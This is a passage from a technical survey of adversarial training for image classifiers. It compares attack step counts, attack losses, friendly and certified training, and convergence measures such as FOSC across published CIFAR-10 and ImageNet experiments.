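This does not contradict Danskin's theorem, because FGSM does not return the maximizer that the theorem requires. The weight update works correctly, since each step in the example lowers the loss at $\delta=1$, as expected from the gradient there. With an exact search in place of FGSM and the same weight update, training would stop at $\theta=0.67$, where the robust loss is lowest.

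Adversarial training leaves out the derivative that accounts for how the attack changes with the weights, but this omission does not cause the failure either. That derivative is zero here because FGSM returns $\delta=1$ for every $\theta\ge0$. The search fails because changing the weights raises the loss elsewhere, while the point FGSM returns stays the same.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a similar comparison on real networks. FGSM training with random starts collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Plain FGSM training that switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began lost its robustness several times, but it recovered each time and ended up robust. Switching to PGD changes only the search for adversarial examples, so a better search was enough to restore robustness.

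The collapse also shows that the smaller-region argument of Mądry and colleagues guarantees little. The argument held for the FGSM examples throughout training, but the network still ended with 0.0% accuracy under PGD. Checking the search once is not enough either, because its accuracy depends on the current weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM attack was within 5% of PGD's loss for more than 20 epochs before it failed.

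## What happens when the training attack is made stronger or weaker

Training with several attack steps seldom collapses the way one-step training does. On CIFAR-10, going from two to ten PGD steps improved robust accuracy by three points, and going from ten to sixteen added another half a point. Adding half a million training images while keeping the attack the same improved robust accuracy by more than seven points.

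### The number of steps

These figures come from Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained a wide residual network with 36 million weights at $\varepsilon=8/255$ and varied the number of steps in the training attack. They tested every network with APGD on two different losses, using five restarts of 100 steps each, followed by an attack that targets the wrong classes separately. On two published networks, the results of this test were within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's. For each setting, they trained two networks and used PGD on held-out images to choose the better one and its best epoch.

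| Attack steps | Step size | Backward passes per update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 2 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 3 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 5 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 9 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 11 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 17 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

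Gowal and colleagues trained the ten-step network ten times, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The 0.16-point gain from two to four steps without extra images could therefore be due to chance. The gain from ten to sixteen steps is about twice the standard deviation.

Both the number of steps and the total distance a pixel can move change down the table. With one, two or four steps, a pixel can move at most 10/255. The allowed range is 16/255 wide, so an attack that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. Ten steps can cover 17.9/255. Some of the gain between four and ten steps may come from this longer reach, and separating the two effects would require a run with four longer steps.

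Enlarging the perturbation set also makes the training attack stronger, without extra passes. Training at $\varepsilon=9.6/255$ and testing at $8/255$ gave 51.81%, a larger gain than training with sixteen steps. The next table compares these gains with others from the same study, all measured from the ten-step baseline.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 attack steps | 51.31% | 0.51 |
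| Training at $\varepsilon=9.6/255$ | 51.81% | 1.01 |
| Averaging the weights over training, best setting | 52.31% | 1.51 |
| Deeper and wider network | 53.24% | 2.44 |
| 500,000 extra images | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| Larger network and extra images | 61.14% | 10.34 |

The extra images came from a collection of 80 million small images, and an ordinary classifier supplied their labels. Training with them took about two hours on 32 TPU cores, compared with an hour and a half for the baseline. Sixteen steps need about one and a half times as many backward passes as ten, so they added more computation than the extra images did and gained a fifteenth as much. In a separate comparison, however, going from 500,000 to a million images lowered robust accuracy from 59.12% to 58.89%, probably because the added images resembled the CIFAR-10 classes less.

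### The loss that the attack climbs

An attack can also change by maximizing a different loss. Gowal and colleagues kept cross-entropy for the weight update and had the attack maximize either cross-entropy, KL divergence or the margin loss. The KL divergence measures how far the prediction on the attacked image has moved from the one on the clean image, and the margin loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score.

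| Loss the attack maximizes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD on the margin loss | Accuracy under the strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% |
| Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |

The margin-trained network does best of the three under PGD on the margin loss, which is the loss its training attack maximized. Under the strong test, it falls two points behind the cross-entropy network. With the extra images, the drop from the weaker test to the stronger one is 6.35 points for margin training and 3.05 for cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues take this as a sign that training on the margin loss caused some gradient masking.

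Danskin's theorem does not justify using one loss in the attack and another in the weight update, even if the search is exact. With ten classes, the perturbation with the largest margin loss may not have the highest cross-entropy. The KL attack also has the problem that it ignores the label, so on an image that the network already gets wrong, it may push the prediction toward the correct class. This may explain its high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy.

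The best attack loss also depends on the training data. TRADES uses a KL divergence as its penalty and usually as its attack loss too. Switching to a cross-entropy attack gave better results without extra images (52.76% against 51.91%) but worse results with them (58.98% against 59.45%).

### Two or three steps on ImageNet

On ImageNet each extra attack step adds a lot of computation, and most training uses one to three steps. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained ConvNeXt networks, a modern convolutional design, with APGD as the training attack. All the networks in the table started from weights produced by ordinary training. They were tested with AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=4/255$ on 5,000 images. Training computation is measured as the number of combined forward and backward passes per training image over the whole run.

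| Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (29 million weights) | 50 | 1 | 100 | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| Small | 50 | 2 | 150 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| Small | 300 | 2 | 900 | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| Small | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 72.70% | 50.16% |
| Large (89 million weights) | 250 | 2 | 750 | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| Large | 250 | 3 | 1,000 | 75.18% | 56.28% |

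A second step added 1.1 points, and a third added 0.70 on the small network and 0.14 on the large one. The 0.14-point gain is seven images out of 5,000, which a different random seed could easily reverse. Singh and colleagues concluded that two steps are a good compromise between robustness and training time.

Other changes mattered much more. With a two-step attack throughout, the small network reached 37.6% when trained from random weights with simple image cropping. Starting from an ordinarily trained network raised this to 42.2%, and heavy data augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images, raised it to 47.5%. The large network reached 54.4% after the same 50 epochs.

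Robust accuracy also depends on the quality of each attack step. On a slightly different small ConvNeXt, training with two steps of APGD gave 46.5% robust accuracy, compared with 45.4% for two steps of ordinary PGD. That gain is as large as the gain from a second step, but clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.0%.

The search matters more when training is one-step and close to collapse. *SORA* describes a fast training method that adapts the attack's step size. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which one-step training collapses easily, removing the adaptive step size cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23% and raised clean accuracy from 84.69% to 89.93%. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that its method had lower clean and adversarial accuracy without the component that allocates the perturbation budget. Neither result shows how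 changing the attack would affect a stable ten-step run.

### Stopping the attack early

Some researchers weaken the attack on purpose. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that the highest-loss perturbation is often a bad training example. PGD can push an image so far across the decision boundary that the network's internal features for it mix with those of another class. A network trained to fit both these images and clean ones loses accuracy on the clean ones, and with a large $\varepsilon$ training may fail altogether.

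Their remedy, friendly adversarial training, uses the perturbation with the *lowest* loss among those that the network misclassifies with some confidence. If there are none, it uses the perturbation with the highest loss, as in standard adversarial training. In practice, PGD stops $\tau$ steps after the network first misclassifies the input, where $\tau$ is small, such as 0, 1 or 2.

Suppose there are two classes, and on a clean image the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score is $-0.8$. If each PGD step raises this difference by 0.5, it reaches 0.2 after two steps and the network misclassifies the image. With $\tau=0$ the friendly attack stops there, at a loss of 0.80. Ten steps would have raised the difference to 4.2 and the loss to 4.21, so training with the friendly attack uses a loss far below the robust loss.

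With $\tau=0$, the early-stopped attack finds a mistake whenever full PGD would have ended on one, because it follows the same path until it stops. To justify the method, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error rate under the worst attack is at most the average clean loss plus the average friendly loss, for any loss that is at least 1 on every misclassified input. A mistake adds the same amount to the error rate however high its loss is, so the bound still holds when a lower loss replaces the maximum. But the proof assumes a search that finds a misclassified perturbation whenever one exists, which PGD does not guarantee.

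In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ grew, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about $\tau=2$. On a wide residual network, friendly training at $\varepsilon=8/255$ reached 89.34% on clean images and 46.13% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for standard PGD training. Friendly training at $\varepsilon=16/255$ reached 87.00% and 49.86%. Zhang and colleagues took the standard figures from an earlier paper instead of retraining that network, so differences in training settings may account for part of the gap.

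Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that a slightly different weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small, could change robust accuracy by more than seven points. They then tested the friendly stopping rule on an 18-layer network at $\varepsilon=8/255$, with everything else fixed. The tolerance $\tau$ increased by one at each of the two epochs shown.

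| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Friendly, $\tau$ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| Friendly, epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Friendly, epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

The friendly networks lose less than a point of robust accuracy under PGD, which fits the original claim, but they lose between 1.9 and 2.6 points under AutoAttack, so the weaker test missed most of the loss. Clean accuracy does rise, by three to four points. Friendly training therefore trades robustness for clean accuracy, as taking fewer steps does. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, going from ten steps to two raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.1. Friendly training may lose slightly less robustness for the same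 gain in clean accuracy, but the networks differ too much to be sure.

Pang and colleagues also tried increasing $\varepsilon$ gradually from zero to $8/255$ over the first 10 to 20 epochs. AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 48.17% and 48.48%, so the gradual increase made no measurable difference.

The idea that some examples are not worth attacking at full strength has better support. In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 training images by the probability that the network gave the correct class under attack, averaged over earlier epochs. They then changed the weight of the robustness penalty in TRADES for the hardest 30% or the easiest 30%. Lowering it on the hard images gained more clean accuracy and lost less robustness than lowering it on the easy ones. Raising it worked best on the easy images.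 They also point out that MART, which gives misclassified examples extra weight, concentrates on the examples that friendly training is meant to avoid.

### Training on a proved upper bound

Certified training replaces the attack loss with a proven upper bound on the robust loss and lowers that bound. The bound that takes the least compute uses intervals. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every value inside the network from the limits in the previous layer, ignoring how the values depend on each other.

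The one-unit network used earlier to illustrate exact solvers shows how loose this can be. Its score difference was $s=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta_1+\delta_2)-1.5\,\delta_2-2$, with a true maximum of 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, which gives an upper bound of 3.5. That bound combines a ReLU value of 2, which requires $\delta_2=1$, with a $-1.5\,\delta_2$ value of 1.5, which requires $\delta_2=-1$. A linear relaxation gave 1.5. The corresponding losses are 0.974 for the true maximum, 1.701 for the relaxation and 3.530 for intervals.

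Training on a tighter bound usually does not work better, although one would expect it to. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained networks with five bounds and measured the share of images they could prove safe. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, where a higher number means the bound proves more. The MNIST results are for $\varepsilon=0.3$ and the CIFAR-10 results are for $8/255$.

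| Bound used in training | Tightness | Proved accuracy, MNIST | Proved accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Jumps as weights change | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | yes | no |
| CROWN at the last layer, intervals before it | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | yes | yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | yes | yes |

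The loosest bound gave the best results on both datasets, except on one FashionMNIST network, where a tighter bound beat it by 41.1% to 40.4%. The optimization must be at fault, because Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best network for the tighter bound has at least as high a proved accuracy. hBox is always tighter than intervals, yet gradient training did worse with hBox.

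The last two columns contain their explanation. Some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, where $w$ is a weight and the input $x$ ranges over $[-1,1]$. For any $w$ between $-1$ and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by zero if the range of $x+w$ lies mostly below zero, and by $x+w$ itself if the range lies mostly above zero. For $w\le0$ it uses zero and gets the correct minimum. For $w$ just above 0 it uses $x+w$, and the bound drops to $w$, which is nearly 0. The gradient on one side of the jump does not reflect this drop.

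Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance $t$ along a gradient, the interval bound is piecewise linear in $t$. The CROWN and DeepZ bounds are ratios of polynomials in $t$, and for a network with three linear layers of 100 units, the degree can be as high as 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. The degree is a worst-case count and does not show how rough the loss is in practice, but measurements during training found that DeepZ's loss was highly non-linear early on.

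The five bounds differ in several ways at once, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for any one cause. A more controlled experiment widened the intervals in the MNIST network either smoothly or with jumps. The version with jumps always gave tighter bounds. At a widening of up to 1, the smooth version averaged 80.0% proved accuracy over four runs. The version with jumps averaged 81.8% with few jumps, so tightness helped, but only 57.0% with the most jumps. At a widening of 0.01, the number of jumps made almost no difference. Attempts to repair CROWN and the other bounds usually improved one property but worsened another, and no repaired bound did better than intervals.

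Combining objectives has worked better. A hybrid method, CROWN-IBP, moves gradually from a CROWN bound to the interval bound during training and often beats intervals alone. Other recent methods mix an upper bound with the attack loss. In the one-unit example, PGD from a bad start finds a loss of 0.474 and the interval bound is 3.530, so an average with a weight of about 0.16 on the interval bound would equal the true loss of 0.974. The right weight differs between images and changes as the network trains, and the mixture is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound on the true loss. Training on such a mixture produced the seven-layer competition network whose proved accuracy was about 35% at $8/255$. This is higher than the 29.0% above, but the network was larger and the verifier stronger.

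### What a better result can show

Because only the attack changed, the step-count experiments show that a stronger attack improved the final network, but not why. Its better search may have kept training closer to the robust loss, but the attack may also have helped in another way, such as by limiting how well the network could fit its training images.

Training at $\varepsilon=9.6/255$ raised robust accuracy at $8/255$ more than six extra attack steps did, even though it targeted a different quantity, the worst-case loss over a larger set. When Gowal and colleagues doubled the number of epochs from 200 to 400, the best robust accuracy on test images fell by 0.64 points. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines late in training while it still improves on the training images. A lower robust loss on the training set can therefore accompany lower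 robust accuracy on test images.

The paradox of certified training shows that an objective closer to the robust loss is not always better to train on. At any fixed weights, hBox is at least as close to the true worst case as intervals are, but training on it produced a worse network. The same could happen with attacks. A search that gets nearer the maximum might return perturbations that switch more abruptly between updates, which would make the weight gradients harder to follow.

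Small gains are just as hard to interpret. Ten steps may already come close to the maximum, or the extra loss found with sixteen steps may barely change the weight gradient. The test attack may also miss part of the difference. Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's components far beyond their default limits on 88 CIFAR-10 images, and for many of them the best result came only after the default stopping point. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same strong attack on the *training* images throughout both training runs and comparing its loss with the loss from each training attack.

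## Which measures of the search predict final robustness

Running AutoAttack throughout training takes too much computation to be practical. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* that running it just once on each of their 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks would take six GPUs at least a year. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that need less computation and might show during training whether the inner search works. Some give useful warning when a run goes wrong, but none has reliably ranked networks trained by different methods.

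| Measure | How to compute it | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss | Training already computes it | Whether the network fits the examples it trains on | Every peak the attack fails to reach |
| Loss gap to a stronger attack | Run the stronger attack on the same images | Part of the training attack's shortfall | Peaks that both attacks miss |
| Spread over restarts | Repeat the attack from random points | Peaks of different heights within reach of a random start | Errors common to every run |
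| FOSC | One input gradient at the perturbation found | An attack that stopped while the loss could still rise | Flat stretches, and peaks that are not the highest |
| Local linearity error | Compare the loss with its straight-line prediction | Bending of the loss inside the perturbation set | Whether the bend hides a peak |
| Step of first failure | Check the prediction after every attack step | How quickly this attack succeeds | Inputs that only a different attack breaks |

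### Four measures during a collapse

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures how far the loss departs from a straight line by taking the largest error of the straight-line prediction anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$\gamma=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\big|L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)-\delta^\top\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\big|.$$

The clean loss, the largest rise that the gradient predicts and $\gamma$ together bound the robust loss from above:

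$$\phi(\theta)\le L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_1+\gamma.$$

The one-coordinate example of catastrophic overfitting shows how far the measures can disagree. In that example, FGSM always returns $\delta=1$, and training raises the weight $\theta$. The table extends the example to $\theta=8$. The loss gap is the robust loss minus the attack loss, and FOSC is measured at the point FGSM returns.

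| $\theta$ | Attack loss | Loss gap | FOSC | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 1.00 | 4.30 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 2.13 | 1.71 | 4.03 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 4.29 | 0.07 | 7.30 |

The attack loss keeps improving as $\theta$ increases. FOSC clearly indicates a problem at $\theta=2$, but by $\theta=8$ it has nearly returned to zero, although the loss gap has more than quadrupled. FOSC is proportional to the gradient, which has almost vanished at $\delta=1$ because the network has become so confident there. Someone who first checked FOSC at $\theta=8$ would wrongly conclude that the search was working.

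The linearity error grows with the gap, but it is already 0.46 at $\theta=0$, where FGSM finds the exact maximum. The error is nonzero there because the logistic loss is curved even when the scores are linear. The upper bound equals the robust loss at $\theta=0$, where both are 1.313, but at $\theta=4$ the bound is 8.11 and the robust loss is 2.18.

Another problem with $\gamma$ is that computing it on real networks requires its own maximization. "Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" used 50 steps of PGD for this, so its values may be too low for the same reasons an attack loss may be. The paper found that $\gamma$ falls as the training attack gets stronger. "Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization" penalizes the same kind of error to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

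A version of the measure that averages over random perturbations needs no search. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) computed it on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The average error was 0.00355 for an ordinarily trained network, which had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 0.0000082 for one trained with three PGD steps, which had 56.16%. A third network, trained with a penalty on the input gradient, was less robust and less linear than the PGD-trained one. It is encouraging that the three networks fell in the expected order, but separating a robust network from a non-robust one is easy when their errors differ by a factor of several hundred. It is harder to separate two adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differ by a few points.

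### The FOSC experiments

Wang and colleagues proposed FOSC in 2019 to monitor training. They trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$, using ten PGD steps of $\varepsilon/4$. They ran the same attack on the test images and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC approached zero, the network's accuracy fell and its average loss rose, both roughly linearly.

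They also followed 20 random images through the attack. FOSC fell toward zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. This is the best argument for FOSC over the raw loss. A loss of 0.8 may be the maximum for one image and half the maximum for another, so we cannot tell from the loss alone whether the attack has finished.

Both results compare images within a single network. To compare networks, Wang and colleagues trained several with 20-step PGD and step sizes from $\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/8$. Training with steps of $\varepsilon/2$ or $\varepsilon/4$ gave the best robustness against every test attack. In the last epoch, FOSC on the training examples was more concentrated near zero for these networks than for the others. The distributions of the loss were almost identical for all the networks, so the training loss could not be used to identify the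 most robust one.

The worst step size was $\varepsilon/8$, possibly because the attack took too few steps to cross the allowed range. Wang and colleagues give the number of steps as 20, but they later describe the best and worst networks of this experiment as trained with 10. Twenty steps of $\varepsilon/8$ can move a pixel by $2.5\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole allowed range of $2\varepsilon$, but ten steps can move it by only $1.25\varepsilon$. If training used 10 steps, FOSC mostly detected an attack that could not reach the far edge of the range.

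In another experiment, the step size was fixed at $\varepsilon/6$ and the number of steps was raised from 10 to 40. Robustness, FOSC and the loss barely changed. Twelve steps of this size are enough to cross the $2\varepsilon$ range from any starting point, so ten come close.

FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 of the 120 training epochs than at epochs 60 and 100, so by this measure PGD converged best on the least trained network. Wang and colleagues suspected that strong attacks so early cause overfitting. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust, and the share of late training examples with a FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. But FOSC may have been low at epoch 10 because a network that has trained for only a few epochs probably has small input gradients, which make FOSC small however good the search is.

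### Dynamic training

The FGSM result led Wang and colleagues to a schedule that strengthens the attack gradually. At epoch $t$, PGD stops working on an example as soon as its FOSC drops to a threshold

$$c_t=\max\!\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\Big),$$

or after ten steps. On CIFAR-10 they set $c_{\max}=0.5$ and $T'=100$. The threshold is then 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100 on, so the last 20 epochs use practically the full attack.

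They compared this with standard PGD training and with a curriculum that adds PGD steps as training proceeds. The last column of the table shows results for 30 steps of PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares scores directly instead of using cross-entropy.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | Standard | 66.31% | 48.65% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
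| 8-layer | Curriculum | 72.40% | 50.47% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8-layer | Dynamic | 72.17% | 52.81% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide residual | Standard | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide residual | Curriculum | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide residual | Dynamic | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

Dynamic training is more robust than standard training in every column, but its lead shrinks as the attack gets stronger. The lead on the wide network is 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD and 0.5 on the Carlini-Wagner loss. On the 8-layer network it is 4.2, 2.4 and 0.9 points. A still stronger attack might erase the lead, but AutoAttack appeared only the following year, so the comparison could not include it. The standard-training figures for the wide network match the ones that Mądry and colleagues had published, so part of the difference may come from other training settings. On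 MNIST the lead is less than a point under every attack.

### What FOSC cannot detect

FOSC is zero, its best possible value, wherever the loss is flat, even if the loss is higher elsewhere. An attack on a network whose gradients have vanished can therefore have an FOSC of zero without moving. This happened on the network whose scores were multiplied by 1,000, where PGD never left its starting point.

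It is also zero at any local maximum, including the lower peak on the one-unit ReLU network, where half of all PGD runs stopped.

FOSC is proportional to the gradient, so its values depend on how confident the network is. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten changes no prediction, but it makes FOSC roughly ten times smaller for inputs near the decision boundary. A threshold such as 0.5 therefore does not mean the same thing for every network.

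A network may not be robust even when the search is perfect. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability on every input is useless, but it has a FOSC of zero, a linearity error of zero, no spread over restarts and no loss gap, because every perturbation maximizes the loss.

The evidence that FOSC predicts final robustness is also limited. Wang and colleagues compared a few step sizes and step counts on one small architecture, and all their test attacks were versions of PGD or FGSM.

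### FOSC as an alarm

FOSC has done better at the more modest task of flagging a training run that has gone wrong. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES. Some runs ended up far less robust than they looked, although only the random seed differed between runs. One such network had 28.72% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 10.42% under AutoAttack, compared with 24.41% and 20.27% for a normal run.

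The gradient-free Square Attack did most of the damage, leaving the bad network with 12.15% accuracy. Training had made the network's gradients misleading to attacks that use them. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 percentage points higher than under Square Attack. By that definition, all 10 runs were unstable at a penalty weight of 1, 7 were at a weight of 3, and none were at a weight of 6.

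Accuracy under PGD hardly changed when a run went bad, and choosing the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy would favour the bad networks. FOSC rose sharply in the same epoch, as did the disagreement between gradients at different steps of the attack, which Li and colleagues measured with the average cosine between the gradients' signs. In some epochs the network was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones, which is also a warning sign in FGSM training.

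FOSC works here because jagged loss surfaces hide these networks' weaknesses. PGD never settles on such surfaces, so the gradient is still large where it stops. FOSC would not detect weaknesses hidden by vanishing gradients.

Li and colleagues then used FOSC to repair training. Whenever its value on the validation images exceeded a threshold, they added Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They had seen some bad runs recover after a large weight update, and the noise was meant to force such an update and move the network out of the jagged region. They also did not save checkpoints whose FOSC was above the threshold. The runs in the last row of the table have the same seeds as the unstable runs.

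| Runs | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Unstable seeds, with the FOSC alarm | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The alarm restored normal robustness but did not improve on it. It required almost no extra computation, since the validation attack already computes the gradient. It distinguishes broken runs from sound ones, but the experiments do not show whether FOSC could distinguish between two sound runs.

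### The step at which an input fails

Another approach is to record when the attack first succeeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained three copies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. One copy trained on clean images. The other two trained on an equal mixture of clean and PGD examples, one at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the other at $\varepsilon=0.2$, with 20 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$. Durgule measured accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts.

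| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | PGD at $\varepsilon=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule took 3,000 test images that it classified correctly, ran PGD once on each from a random start, and recorded the loss, gradient and prediction after every step. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. The cosine between successive gradients at the start of the attack was no more useful as a guide to robustness, averaging 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust network trained at 0.2. The networks did differ in the distribution of the step at which each image first failed. Images failed at once on the clean-trained network and at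 scattered steps on the network trained at 0.1, while many survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2.

Durgule concludes that the step of failure reflects robustness more directly than the loss curve does, but the comparison is uneven. The loss curves come from attacks at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where the two networks' robust accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, while the 60-point difference that the curves supposedly fail to show is at $\varepsilon=0.2$. One would expect networks that perform similarly at $\varepsilon=0.1$ to have similar loss curves there.

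The scattered failures are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy table. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 85% of the images that the first network classifies correctly are still classified correctly after even three restarts of the attack, compared with 89% for the second, so both distributions should have a tall bar at the last step. The height of that bar is the robust accuracy under this attack among images that the network classifies correctly without it, so the step count adds information only about the images that fail.

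#### Training on the step count

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, weights each image's training loss by how many PGD steps the image withstands, giving more weight to images that fail early. The idea is that training should concentrate on images close to the decision boundary when the network's size is limited.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, pointed out two flaws in the step count. First, it depends on the path of the attack. One image withstood all 50 steps of ordinary PGD, whose loss stopped rising at about step 14, but a version with momentum and an adaptive step size got the image misclassified at step 15. Second, the count is coarse. With a ten-step attack, all images that survive every step get the same value, even though some of them are vulnerable.

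Their replacement, MAIL, weights each image by its probability margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with eight methods, five times each. One of the eight, AWP, also perturbs the network's weights during training.

| Method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL on standard adversarial training | 55.25% | 44.22% |
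| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL on TRADES | 53.68% | 50.60% |
| MART | 53.50% | 48.40% |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| AWP | 52.63% | 47.00% |
| Standard adversarial training | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.78% | 43.90% |

The bottom six rows are in the same order under both attacks. The two methods that rank highest under PGD come sixth and last under AutoAttack. Both reweight the images in standard adversarial training, which suggests that the weighting trained the network to resist PGD in particular. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found the same pattern in almost all the methods it tested that emphasize important images. They beat standard training under PGD but lost to it under the worst of several attacks.

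More steps and restarts would not have exposed GAIRAT's weakness. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained it on a wide residual network. Its reported accuracy was 53.76% under 20 steps of PGD, and 40 steps with five restarts lowered this only to 50.32%. Multiplying the network's scores by 10 inside the 20-step attack lowered accuracy to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on a network from standard adversarial training, raising accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61%. GAIRAT's scores are probably so close together that the cross-entropy gradient mixes the directions toward all nine wrong classes, and scaling up the scores lets the direction toward the strongest wrong class dominate.

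### Ranking networks across training methods

Comparing accuracy under different attacks is the most dependable of these measures, but the normal difference depends on the network and the attacks. It was about 4 points in Li and colleagues' sound runs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a wide residual network trained with a one-step method had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a difference of about 9 points.

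Kim and colleagues ran the broadest test of the measures that need less compute. Their 1,344 networks covered three architectures, four training methods, one or ten attack steps, four batch sizes, and several other choices. They computed more than 20 measures on the training images and compared each with accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD, using Kendall's $\tau$. This is 1 when two rankings agree completely, $-1$ when they are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated.

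The attack loss predicted robustness about as well as any other measure, with a $\tau$ of $-0.58$. In about 79% of pairs of networks, the one with the lower attack loss is more robust. A measure of how sharply the outputs change within the perturbation set had a $\tau$ of $-0.40$, and the size of the input gradient at the attacked images had a $\tau$ of $-0.38$. No measure explained more than 48% of the variation in test robustness, even when combined with the attack loss.

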